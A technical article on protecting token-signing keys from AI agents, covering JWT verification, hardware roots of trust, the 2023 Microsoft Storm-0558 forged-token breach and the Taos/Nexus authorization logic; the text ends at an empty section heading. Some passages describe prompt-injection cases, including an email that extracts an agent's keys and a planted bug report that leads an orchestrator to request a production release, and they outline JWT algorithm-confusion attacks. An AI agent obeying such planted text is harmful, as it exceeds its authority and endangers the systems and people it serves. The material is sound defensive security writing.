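# Keeping signing keys out of an AI agent's reach: hardware and cryptographic roots of trust against forged authorization tokens

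## How signatures and tokens work, and why an agent should not hold the key

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and the surrounding software carries it out, by running a command, calling a web service or sending a message to another agent. The receiving service must check that the agent has permission, usually through an authorization token, which is a signed or encrypted message that states what its holder may do, for how long and at which service. Signing requires a secret number called the signing key, and anyone who has the key can sign anything.

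Agents are a bad place to keep a signing key because they read text from strangers and sometimes follow instructions hidden in it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes agents that already sign code changes, documents and software releases. Their keys sit in plain files, environment variables or container memory, where any tool the agent can call can read them. In the paper's example, from early 2026, instructions planted in an email were enough to extract private keys from OpenClaw, an agent framework, in under five minutes.

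The alternative is to keep the key where the agent cannot read it, in a security chip, an isolated part of the processor, or a trusted kernel. A trusted kernel is a small protected component outside the agent's control that holds keys and decides which requests to sign. Whichever component holds the key serves as a root of trust. Everyone else assumes that it behaves correctly and relies on that assumption when trusting other keys and software.

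### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the signing key private and gives the public key to anyone who wants to check signatures. In RSA, a common scheme, the signer uses a hash function to condense a message of any length into a short fingerprint, then pads the fingerprint out to a large number `h`. The signature is `s = h^d mod n`, where `d` is the secret part of the signing key. The recipient uses the public numbers `n` and `e` to compute `s^e mod n`, which gives back `h` if the signature is genuine, and compares the result with the `h` computed from the received message. Changing one character of the message changes the fingerprint, so the comparison fails. The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to work out `d` from `n` and `e`.

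A successful signature check shows that someone with the signing key signed exactly this message, but not why they signed it. For agents, that limitation matters more than any detail of the arithmetic.

Some systems instead use a message authentication code (MAC), for which the issuer and recipient share one secret. The recipient checks the code by recomputing it. This is fast, but every service that can check a token can also make one, so each additional service is another place where an attacker could steal the secret. With a key pair, a break-in at the checking service exposes only a public key.

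### What a token contains and what the verifier checks

Most of the terms here come from OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person or company authorize a program to act at another service without giving it a password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth 2.0. An authorization server issues the token, a client presents it, and a resource server accepts or refuses it. Below, "verifier" means any service, tool or agent that accepts or refuses a token.

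*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a common token format. A signed JWT consists of three strings separated by periods: a header, a set of named fields and the signature. The format makes every field optional, but *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) requires seven: issuer, subject, audience, expiry, time of issue, a unique identifier and the identity of the client. The token should also include a scope, the list of permitted actions, if the client asked for one. Anyone who obtains the token can read all of these fields unless the issuer also encrypts it.

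For example, a company might use an orchestrating agent to run software releases. The orchestrator assigns a deployment agent to install version 4.2 of the billing program once, on a test machine. It signs a token and sends it to the deployment agent, which presents it to the release server. The release server is the verifier and also does the installing.

| Field | Value | What the release server checks |
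|---|---|---|
| Type | access token | It is not some other signed message, such as a proof of login |
| Algorithm | RS256 (RSA with a 256-bit hash) | The server allows this algorithm for this issuer |
| Issuer | orchestrator | The server trusts this issuer, and the key that verifies the signature belongs to it |
| Subject | deployment agent | The server knows this agent |
| Audience | release server | The name is the server's own |
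| Scope | install billing 4.2 on test | The request is for this action and no other |
| Issued / expires | 14:00 / 14:05 | The expiry time has not passed |
| Identifier | c81f | No earlier request used the same identifier |

The table omits the client field, which would repeat the subject here because no human user is involved. Bertocci's compulsory checks do not include the last row, so a server that wants a token to work only once has to keep its own record of identifiers. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025) also requires the server to check the token's scope against the requested action at every request.

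Mistakes in these checks can be as bad as a stolen key. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's guidance, describes several. The token's header names the algorithm, and an attacker can write the header. Some software accepted "none" as the algorithm and skipped the signature check, while other software blocked "none" but accepted "noNE". An attacker could also change the algorithm from RS256, an RSA signature, to HS256, a MAC. Some libraries then checked the MAC using the issuer's RSA public key as the shared secret, so anyone who had the public key could compute a valid MAC. None of these attacks required the private signing key, so locking it in hardware would not have prevented them.

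The draft also requires the verifier to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. Without this check, the verifier would accept a valid signature made with the wrong party's key.

### Copying the token, stealing the key, asking for a signature

Suppose first that an attacker copies the orchestrator's token from a log file. As described so far, it is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as one that works the same way for anyone who holds it. The attacker can use it only until 14:05, and only to deploy billing 4.2 on the test machine. Changing the scope or expiry would invalidate the signature, and any other server would reject the token because its audience field names the release server. If the release server records the identifiers of used tokens, the attacker must also present the token before the deployment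 agent does.

The damage is small only because the token is narrow and short-lived. Lifetimes vary widely, even in the standards' own examples. Jones and Hardt's sample token lasts an hour, while the issue and expiry dates in Bertocci's sample are about 245 days apart. Neither is a recommendation, but an attacker who copied a token like Bertocci's could use it for months.

Proof of possession makes a bare copy useless. It requires whoever presents a token to show control of a particular private key as well. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one version. In the example it would run like this:

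1. The deployment agent creates its own key pair and signs its request for a token.
2. The orchestrator ties the token to the deployment agent's public key.
3. With each request to the release server, the deployment agent sends a fresh signature over the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The release server checks that signature and confirms that the key behind it is the one to which the orchestrator tied the token.

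The person with the log file now has a token but not the key that goes with it. However, the deployment agent now holds a private key of its own, and we also have to decide where to keep that key.

Theft of the orchestrator's signing key is far worse. The thief can write a token on their own computer that names the orchestrator as issuer, permits any software on any production machine and expires next year, and it will pass every check in the table. Proof of possession does not help, because the issuer chooses which public key a token is tied to, and a thief acting as issuer can choose their own. The orchestrator's logs have no record of the forgeries, because they were made on another computer. The forgeries stop working only when the release server stops accepting the key, and then the orchestrator's genuine tokens fail too.

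Using separate keys for separate purposes gives only limited protection. Bertocci notes that a verifier cannot tell which of an issuer's published keys is for access tokens, so it has to accept all of them. A thief who steals any one of those keys can therefore forge access tokens.

If the orchestrator's key is moved into a trusted kernel that signs on request, the attacker cannot reach the key but can still file a bug report with a line, written like an order from management, saying that hotfix 4.3 must go to production immediately. The orchestrator reads the report, accepts the line as a real order and requests a token. If the kernel's rules allow production releases, the kernel signs the token and the release server installs the hotfix. Sambrook and Sovio treat this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. They point out that the hardware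 cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one caused by injected text.

The same limit appeared in web browsers before it became a concern for agents. A browser can hold a private key that no script can extract, but Fett and colleagues concede that malicious code running inside the web application can still use the key to sign. They say there is most likely no feasible defence at this layer beyond keeping such code out. According to the IETF, keeping the key in a security module at least protects tokens while the client is offline and the attacker cannot reach the module.

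That protection can still fail. Fett and colleagues describe an attacker who briefly gains access, has the key sign proofs with future timestamps, and saves them to use later. They propose that the server require each proof to include an unpredictable value chosen by the server. The orchestrator's kernel has a similar problem with tokens. If the requester sets the expiry time, an attacker with one minute of access can obtain tokens that stay valid for a year, so the kernel should set it.

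### Forged tokens and misused signatures

These attacks differ in what the attacker ends up with. A *forged token* passes a signature check even though its supposed issuer never made it. The key thief produces forged tokens, and so does the attacker who gets "noNE" past a poorly written library. A *misused signature* is a genuine signature that the key holder was induced to make for a purpose nobody authorized, like the one on the hotfix token. The token copied from the log fits neither category, because the orchestrator made it as intended and the wrong person is using it.

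In the standard definition of a secure signature scheme, the attacker may ask the key holder to sign as many messages as they like, and breaks the scheme only by producing a valid signature on a message the holder never signed. Therefore, even a secure scheme with a perfectly protected key does not stop an attacker from getting the holder to sign something it should not.

Hiding the key may not stop an attacker from getting hotfix 4.3 into production, but it does mean, most importantly, that the attacker needs a separate request for each bad token. Each request goes through a component that can refuse it, limit how many tokens it signs and keep a record, and an attacker who loses access can get no more tokens. If an agent holds its own key, injected text can make it sign something or hand over the key.

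Keeping the key in a protected component helps more if that component controls what it signs. Many key stores sign whatever bytes or hash the caller submits, so an attacker who can reach one can get a signed token with any scope and any expiry. While the access lasts, this is nearly as good as having the key. A component that builds the token itself, or at least checks the scope and audience before signing, leaves the attacker much less able to forge tokens.

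### Hardware that can hold the key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device, often a network appliance or a plug-in card, that stores keys and signs without releasing them. Software on the host refers to a key by a handle, a number containing no key material, and receives only the finished signature. This keeps the key from the host's administrators and from every program on the host, including the operating system. Tamper-resistant construction is meant to protect the keys from someone with physical access to the device. Sambrook and Sovio add that the strongest guarantee covers only keys generated inside the device, since an imported key has already existed elsewhere. An HSM does not protect against a caller with a valid session.

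A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a cheaper, slower security chip built into most business computers. It also signs without releasing keys, so malware that searches the disk or a thief who copies it cannot get a usable key. The chip also records which software started. As the machine boots, each stage sends the chip a hash of the next stage before running it, and the chip combines each hash with the contents of registers that software cannot reset without a restart. An owner can tie a key to particular register values, so that the chip will not use the key if different software has booted. TPMs protect less well against physical attacks, and researchers have read secrets off the wiring between some of these chips and the processor.

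A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a feature of the main processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Typically the processor encrypts the isolated memory and blocks other software from reading it. TEEs are often meant to protect against the cloud company that owns the computer, or anyone who has broken into that company's systems. An HSM usually offers a fixed set of operations, whereas a TEE can run ordinary programs, so a designer can put both the signing key and the rules for using it inside the TEE. But a TEE shares its processor and memory chips with other software, which gives an attacker more ways in than a separate device would. The operating system also still controls when the isolated program runs and which messages reach it.

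Attestation lets a remote party check what software a machine is running. The hardware measures the software it has loaded by computing a hash of it, then signs a report containing that measurement. It signs with its own key, which the manufacturer has certified. The recipient checks the certificate, then the signature, then whether the measurement matches a program it has reason to trust. A fresh random number in the report shows that the report is not an old one. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a separate service may appraise the evidence on the recipient's behalf. One of its examples is a bank that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state. A company could use attestation to release the orchestrator's signing key only to a machine running the approved kernel. The measurement only identifies the program, so an approved kernel with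 a bug in its rules would still pass the check.

### Four levels of attacker

The IETF's attacker model for OAuth mostly covers people outside the client who run malicious websites, control the network, or have obtained a token. Attacks on agents often start inside the client, and their severity depends on how much access the attacker has. At the first level, the attacker can only place text where the agent will read it. At the second, the attacker controls the agent's process and can run code with the agent's permissions. The third level is control of the host operating system, and the fourth is physical access to the machine. An agent is compromised if an attacker has reached either of the first two levels.

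The table shows whether each attacker can read the key itself, assuming that the protected component works as designed.

| Attacker has | Key in a file open to the agent | Key in a separate process on the same machine | Key in an HSM or TPM | Key in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Yes, if the agent has a tool that reads files | No | No | No |
| The agent's process | Yes | No | No | No |
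| The host operating system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Physical access | Usually | Usually | Depends on the device | Depends on the processor |

Security claims mean little unless we know which row they refer to. Sambrook and Sovio, for instance, defend against injected text but explicitly exclude physical attacks on the HSM and a compromised operating system kernel (the core of the operating system, not a trusted kernel in the sense used here).

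A "No" in the table means only that the attacker cannot steal the key. An attacker at any level may still be able to misuse the key to obtain signatures, and this gets easier at higher levels. An attacker who can only inject text has to persuade the model to request a signature, while one who controls the process can write the request directly. An attacker who controls the operating system can also defeat human approval if the confirmation prompt appears on the same machine, by showing the approver one action and sending another for signature.

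## The 2023 Microsoft breach: one stolen signing key and forged tokens

In May 2023 a hacking group began using forged tokens to read other people's email, including that of senior US officials. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which gave it the same power as the thief who steals the orchestrator's key. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows what the theft of an issuer's key looks like in practice, and investigators documented it in unusual detail.

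Microsoft calls the group behind the breach Storm-0558 (Antique Typhoon since August 2024) and believes, with moderate confidence, that it is a China-based espionage group. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

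The attackers got into government and company mail because of two separate failures. The signing key left the system that should have protected it, and its theft alone would have exposed only personal accounts. But Microsoft's email service also failed to check which accounts the key was authorized to sign for, so it accepted tokens signed with that key for government and company accounts.

### From the key to the mailboxes

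Microsoft runs two systems that issue tokens for its services. One handles personal accounts, such as those at Outlook.com. The other, Entra ID (Azure Active Directory at the time), handles company and government accounts. Microsoft (2023) explained in its first statement, on 11 July, that each system has its own keys, which should be valid only in that system. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for personal accounts.

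Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) sets out how the attackers used it:

1. They wrote a token for the person whose mail they wanted and signed it with the stolen key.
2. They presented it to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's hosted email, which checked the signature and let them in.
3. They asked an interface inside Outlook Web Access for a second token, which opens the mail store. Microsoft's own software issued this one, on the strength of the forgery.
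4. They ran scripts that used the second token to download messages and attachments.

A design flaw in the interface in step 3 made it accept tokens it had issued earlier, so the attackers could keep renewing their access without forging more tokens, and revoking the stolen key might not have ended that access. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 26 June. The next day it made Outlook Web Access refuse tokens signed with the key, and by 29 June it had replaced the key and revoked every other consumer signing key then valid. On 3 July it blocked tokens already issued with the key for the affected consumer customers. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which seems inconsistent with the Board's own finding that Microsoft discovered the forgery on 26 June.

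The Board found that the attackers got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the start of the breach to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days.

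These numbers are small compared with the access the attackers could have had. Together with the faulty check, the stolen key could open practically any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It could also have opened other Microsoft and third-party applications that trusted it. Microsoft thinks the attackers held back to avoid detection.

### How a customer noticed

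As in the orchestrator example, the issuer's logs held no trace of the forgeries. Security analysts at the State Department were the first to notice anything. They had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that checked which applications were opening mailboxes and compared them with the normal pattern. On 16 June it raised several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

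The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. The department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and could not search its past activity, because Microsoft had never collected the data. The Board heard that even among customers who had the log, few analysed it in any detail.

Microsoft's investigators first assumed that the attackers were copying genuine tokens from infected devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, but this did not help the investigation. The breakthrough came when Microsoft's analysts found that the credentials in use at the mail service matched no token in the issuer's logs. They suspected a stolen enterprise key, but then found that the signatures came from a consumer key.

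The attackers were easy to trace because no Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any enterprise token signed with one had to be theirs. If they had stolen an enterprise key instead, investigators would presumably have had to compare tokens with the issuing records one at a time.

### The check that should have failed

Applying the release server's checks from the earlier example to a forged token for a government mailbox shows where the mail service went wrong.

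| Check | Result for the forged token |
|---|---|
| Type | Passes, since the attackers write this field |
| Algorithm | Passes, since the key is a real one for an allowed algorithm |
| Signature | Passes, since the attackers have the signing key |
| Issuer | Should fail, because a consumer key cannot vouch for an enterprise account |
| Subject | Passes, since the token names a real user |
| Audience | Passes, since the attackers can name the mail service |
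| Scope | Passes, since the attackers can grant themselves whatever they need |
| Issued / expires | Passes, since the attackers choose the dates |
| Identifier | Passes a test for reuse, since the attackers can write a new one each time |

Only the issuer check depends on something the attackers could not write for themselves. If they named the enterprise system as issuer, the key did not belong to it. If they named the consumer system, that system had no authority over a government mailbox. The mail service checked neither point. In effect it asked whether the signature was valid under

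`some key in (consumer keys + enterprise keys)`

when it should have asked whether the signature was valid under

`some key in keys(issuer)`, where `issuer` may vouch for this account.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the email system did not check which kind of account a key was for. Customers wanted applications that worked with both consumer and enterprise accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both at one shared address. It updated its documentation to explain which keys to accept for which accounts. But it did not add this check to the library that developers used, which verified only that a signature was mathematically valid. When the email developers switched to the shared address in 2022, they assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks and added none of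 their own.

This is an easy mistake to make. As long as a service fetches only the enterprise keys, it rejects consumer signatures without an explicit rule. Once the key lists are merged, the same code accepts both kinds of signature. A release server that takes tokens from several orchestrators and keeps all their public keys in one list could have the same flaw.

Fixing this check would not have protected personal accounts. The consumer key was the right key for those accounts, so a forged Outlook.com token would have passed even a perfect verifier that relied on the token's signature and fields.

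### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft had automated key replacement (rotation) in the enterprise system and meant to do the same for the consumer one, but had not yet done so. In 2021, a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alerts for the age of keys in use.

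Microsoft describes the stolen key as inactive, meaning that its own systems were no longer supposed to sign new tokens with it. The attackers could still forge tokens with it because verifiers still accepted its signatures. To retire a key properly, the issuer also has to make every verifier stop trusting the matching public key.

The Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished the automation or set up alerts for old keys. This seems right, though alerts would have helped only if someone had acted on them. We also can't rule out that the attackers would have stolen a newer key instead, because nobody knows how they got this one.

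### How the key got out

Microsoft never established how or when the attackers took the key. On 6 September 2023 it published what it called the most probable route, but said it had no logs of the theft itself. According to this account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory at that moment. A timing bug left the key in the dump, staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and scanning tools failed to detect the key. The attackers later took over the account of an engineer who could access that environment.

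The Stack (2023) reported that many security professionals welcomed the post-mortem, and quoted a former National Security Agency employee who thought it had "reset the bar" for transparency. But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the post-mortem was wrong and told the Board in November 2023, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

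The correction also changed two details. It said the timing bug affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had earlier described moving dumps out as standard practice, but now said only that its rules had not forbidden it. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let the key out and the attackers then reached it through the engineer's account.

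Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The attackers broke into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. The engineer had come from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. The attackers copied an authentication token, replayed it to pass as the engineer, and looked for documents about identity systems. However, Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this break-in to the key. It was working through 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to derive the private key from the public one.

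The Board considered losing a key by unknown means much worse than losing one by known means, because the owner cannot tell whether the vulnerability remains. The Board also could not rule out that the attackers had taken other keys. Microsoft has offered one piece of evidence that they had not. After it disabled the stolen key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens and then returned to phishing, which it probably would not have done if it had another working key.

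### What Microsoft changed

In November 2023 Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, and it has published progress reports since. All the figures below are Microsoft's own. Nobody knows how the key got out, so some judgements about what each change would have prevented must be conditional. In its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, Microsoft claims only that the new protections address the routes it suspects the attackers used.

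Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says that both token systems now generate and store their signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), in the public cloud and the US government cloud. This would have stopped a thief from copying the key from a disk, a backup or a configuration file. It might not have stopped a thief from taking the key from a crash dump, because Microsoft's reports describe HSM-based *storage* with signing services on separate virtual machines, which suggests that the key leaves the HSM for signing. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not cope with the largest workloads. Microsoft has since announced a chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, that is meant to let servers use a key inside the hardware without the delay of a network call.

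No form of storage protects a private key that an attacker can compute from the public key. Preventing that attack requires a different signature scheme, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets 2029 as the target for moving critical products to cryptography that resists quantum computers.

**Signing in confidential virtual machines.** Confidential virtual machines are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine. Microsoft had moved its consumer signing service to them by April 2025, and about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID by that November. In slides for a confidential computing conference, Russinovich (2026) gives the figure as 100% for a Microsoft token-signing service.

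If the key did escape in a crash dump, whether memory encryption would have protected it depends on which software wrote the dump. A dump taken by the host would contain only encrypted memory. But software inside the virtual machine works with decrypted memory, so if it crashed and wrote its own dump, the key could still be in it. *Strengthening identity protection in the face of highly sophisticated attacks* (Weinert, 2023) presented Microsoft's plan for these machines as a way to keep keys from leaking even when the underlying processes are compromised. That claim is reasonable for processes outside the protected machine, but it seems too strong for the signing process itself, since whoever controls that process can probably read any data the process can, and can certainly request signatures. A later section covers the further problem of attacks on the processors.

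Since September 2024, Microsoft has rotated these signing keys automatically. Of all the changes, this one would most clearly have made a key from 2016 useless by 2023, provided that verifiers also dropped the old public keys. It would not have stopped attackers who used a stolen key immediately, or who had lasting access and could steal each new key.

Microsoft has been moving its services to one standard library that checks tokens, including which keys may sign for which accounts. The library validated 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issues for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. If the mail service had used such a library in 2023, the attackers could have reached only personal accounts.

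The percentages are shares of tokens, though, and an attacker with a stolen key needs only one valuable application that still has faulty code. Sharing code also doesn't solve the problem by itself. The mail developers were already using a Microsoft library, and they made their mistake because its incomplete check misled them.

By September 2024 Microsoft had begun to put proprietary data into its tokens, so that a forged token without the data would raise an alarm. Had it done so before the 2023 breach, it might have detected the attackers weeks earlier. The Board recommended the technique but warned that an attacker may notice the data and copy it.

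Microsoft also now keeps security logs for its identity systems for at least two years. With better logs, investigators might have learned how the attackers got the key, though the logs would not have prevented the breach. Two years is still a tight limit for a case like this one, where the suspected theft was in 2021 and the breach was discovered in June 2023. The Board asked for logs that cover the whole time a key is in use and at least two years after it expires.

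**Stateful validation** is the Board's term for checking tokens against a record of what was issued. The issuer stores the identifier of every token it creates, and the verifier looks the token up before accepting it. Google rebuilt much of its identity system this way after hackers broke into the company in 2009. This check would have stopped every forgery in this case, for both personal and government accounts, however the thief got the key, because the thief still could not have added entries to Microsoft's database. By November 2025 Microsoft reported high coverage for critical tokens.

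The Board notes that stateful validation does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company to identify their users. It also does not protect against misused signatures, because the database will list tokens with those signatures as genuine.

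## Taos and Nexus: operating systems that sign on behalf of programs

Microsoft's mail service checked that a known key had signed each token, but not that the key had authority over the mailbox. Three decades earlier, researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had developed a precise way to state and check such authority for programs as well as keys. In their design, a program doesn't need its own signing key. The operating system already tracks which program sent each message, so it can attach the program's name and do any signing itself.

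Two research systems work this way, with the operating system serving as the trusted kernel. DEC's researchers built Taos and used it in the early 1990s. A group mostly at Cornell University published Nexus in 2011. It applies similar ideas to ordinary PCs with a TPM.

### The "speaks for" relation

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts from an older idea, the reference monitor, which is a guard in front of a resource, such as a file or a device, that examines every request and decides whether to allow it. The release server in the earlier example is a reference monitor. The guard has to work out who made each request using only the channel it came through, which may be a wire, a network connection, or a signature that checks under a particular public key.

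The paper uses the word "principal" for any source of statements, including people, machines, programs and keys. `A says s` means that the guard may proceed as though A had made the statement s. `A ⇒ B`, read as "A speaks for B", means that the guard may treat whatever A says as coming from B too:

`if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s`

For example, if Alice's public key speaks for Alice, a message whose signature verifies under that key counts as Alice's. The relation is transitive, so if A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C.

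New facts of this kind come from the handoff rule, under which a principal can appoint others to speak for it:

`if A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A`

Only A and those who already speak for A can make the appointment. If the thieves of Microsoft's consumer key had signed a statement that their key spoke for the enterprise system, the statement would have had no effect under this rule, because the key did not already speak for that system. Lampson and colleagues concede that the general rule is too powerful for groups. Every member speaks for the group, so any member could admit an outsider.

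A principal can also act in a role, which limits its authority. `M as OS` stands for machine M running a particular operating system. M speaks for `M as OS`, but not the other way round, so a guard can grant the machine access only while it runs that system.

### From the hardware key to one program

Suppose the orchestrator runs on machine M, and the release server trusts a certification authority, with key `Kca`, to certify which key belongs to which machine. The server ends up with four statements.

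| | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | `Kca says (Km ⇒ M)` | The authority certifies the machine's hardware key, `Km`, at installation |
| b | `Km says (Kn ⇒ M as OS)` | At each start, the machine's firmware creates a new key, `Kn`, for the operating system and signs this |
| c | `Kn says (C ⇒ M as OS as Orchestrator)` | The operating system states which program is using channel `C` |
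| d | `C says "install billing 4.2 on test"` | The request arrives on channel `C` |

The server then reasons as follows:

1. It trusts the authority to speak for M on this matter, so statement (a) and the handoff rule give `Km ⇒ M`.
2. M speaks for itself in any role, so `Km ⇒ M as OS`. With statement (b), the handoff rule gives `Kn ⇒ M as OS`.
3. In the same way, `Kn` speaks for `M as OS as Orchestrator`, so it can appoint the channel. Statement (c) gives `C ⇒ M as OS as Orchestrator`.
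4. The request in (d) therefore counts as a request from the orchestrator, running on that operating system, on that machine. The server looks up whether this principal may install billing 4.2.

The orchestrator holds no private key in this chain. Only the firmware can read the private half of `Km`, and the hardware must hide it from the operating system until the next reset. Otherwise any operating system that the machine loaded could impersonate any other. The operating system holds the private half of `Kn`. Channel `C` is the operating system's connection to the server, with the orchestrator's process number attached. Before making statement (c), the operating system hashes the program it has loaded and looks for a certificate that links this hash to the name "Orchestrator".

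Lampson and colleagues also name the user a program works for. In their example, an accounting program's requests arrive under the name `WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl`, where `WS` is the workstation and `bwl` is the user. The user has to delegate authority, and the recipient has to accept it. Because the name includes the program as well as the user, a guard can allow a request from the accounting program and refuse the same request from a game the same user is running.

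### Taos in daily use

*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) reports that nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff used the system every day for a year, mostly to reach a shared file system.

A program refers to each identity it may use by a 96-bit number, which is not secret. When the program asks the operating system to do something with an identity, the kernel adds a tag for the calling process, which the program cannot choose. If a request goes to another machine, that machine asks the sender's operating system for proof. The sender's system supplies it only if its table lists that process as an owner of the identity, so a program cannot use another program's identity just by learning its number.

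A person's key gets similar protection. It stays in memory just long enough to sign a delegation at login, and programs then work under that delegation. When the person logs out, the workstation discards a temporary key that it needs to renew the delegation, so within about 30 minutes it can no longer act for that person.

On the machines of the time, making an RSA signature took 248 milliseconds and checking one took 16. A logged-in user's first request to a server took 143 milliseconds to authenticate, and delegating to a user on another machine took 671. These delays were tolerable because the receiving program remembered the result for up to 30 minutes. As a result, a server may go on accepting an identity for that long after its owner has given it up.

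The deployed system lacked two protections that were in the design. The workstations had no firmware that could protect a hardware key, so Taos only imitated secure startup by creating the boot certificate in software. Requests were also sent unsigned, because encrypting them in software was too slow. The year of use is good evidence that people can tolerate such a system, but little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker.

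Older applications expected a plain user name, so Taos shortened "workstation for Bob" to "Bob" for them. If a system for AI agents did the same, a server could not tell Bob from Bob's agent.

### Nexus: signatures only at the edge of the machine

*Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) uses the same "speaks for" relation in Nexus. To make a statement, a program passes only the text to the kernel, through a system call named `say`. The kernel identifies the process that made the call, writes that process's name in front of the text, and stores the result, which the paper calls a label.

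A label needs no signature while it stays on the machine. A signature protects a message that passes through untrusted parties, but a label passes only through the kernel on its way from one program to another. Both programs already depend on the kernel for everything, including the privacy of their memory. Signing the label would not remove the need to trust the kernel, which could misuse the key anyway. Lampson and colleagues had made the same argument against encrypting messages between processes on one machine. Omitting the signature also saves time, since accepting a signed label in Nexus took about a thousand times as long as accepting an unsigned one.

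Another machine has no such link to the kernel, so a label that leaves must carry proof. Nexus builds the proof from the TPM upwards:

1. The TPM contains a secret key that the manufacturer put there.
2. When Nexus first starts, it has the TPM generate a Nexus key. The TPM makes this key available only when its registers show that the same version of the kernel has started. A certificate from the TPM identifies the key.
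3. At each start, the kernel also creates a boot key. A hash of its public half goes into the name of every process, so that process 23 today is not confused with process 23 after a restart.
4. To export a label, the kernel writes it out as a standard certificate with the full name of the process and signs it with the Nexus key.

The recipient can then read the label as `TPM says kernel says labelstore says process 23 says S`, where the labelstore is the kernel's storage for labels. The recipient must still decide whether to trust that make of TPM, that version of Nexus and that program.

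An exported certificate still passes verification after the statement in it has stopped being true. For facts that can change, such as the time or a user's remaining disk space, Nexus therefore has the guard query a program responsible for the fact. The program returns yes or no, and the guard cannot pass the answer on. Stateful validation, which the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended after the Microsoft breach, likewise makes a new query instead of trusting an old signature.

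The kernel can also hold ordinary signing keys for programs, and an owner can set separate rules for who may sign with a key and who may export it. For example, the orchestrator could be allowed to sign with a key but not to export it. AgentKernel, covered in the next section, holds keys for AI agents in a similar way.

Nexus checks permissions quickly. If the kernel has cached an earlier decision, the check adds about 456 processor cycles. If it has to call a guard, the operation takes about 12,400 cycles, or 6 microseconds on the test machine. On a small demonstration social network, permission checks slowed the web server by at most 6%, whereas encrypting its stored files cut throughput by up to 85%. An AI agent's model often takes seconds to choose an action, so the time these checks take would hardly matter.

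### What a compromised program can and cannot say

Suppose two programs run on one Nexus machine. Process 23 is the orchestrator, and process 31 is a helper that reads incoming bug reports. The release server accepts orders only from the orchestrator. An attacker takes over the helper and wants to deploy hotfix 4.3 to production.

The attacker can have the helper state that the hotfix has approval. The kernel records

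`process 31 says approved(hotfix 4.3)`

and the server refuses, because it does not take orders from process 31. The attacker can try putting the orchestrator's name inside the statement:

`process 31 says (process 23 says approved(hotfix 4.3))`

This shows only that process 31 attributes those words to process 23. Process 31 also cannot authorize itself to speak for process 23. The statement `process 31 says (process 31 ⇒ process 23)` has no effect under the handoff rule, because process 31 does not already speak for process 23. If a process contradicts itself, anything follows, as in ordinary logic, but Nexus's logic attributes those conclusions only to that process.

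The attacker can still have the helper pass on the planted bug report from the earlier example. If the orchestrator accepts the report and orders the hotfix, the kernel will correctly record that process 23 gave the order. The protection also works only between processes. If a company runs ten agents inside one process, the kernel treats them as one program, and an attacker who controls that process can act as any of them.

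### Kernel bugs, hashes and updates

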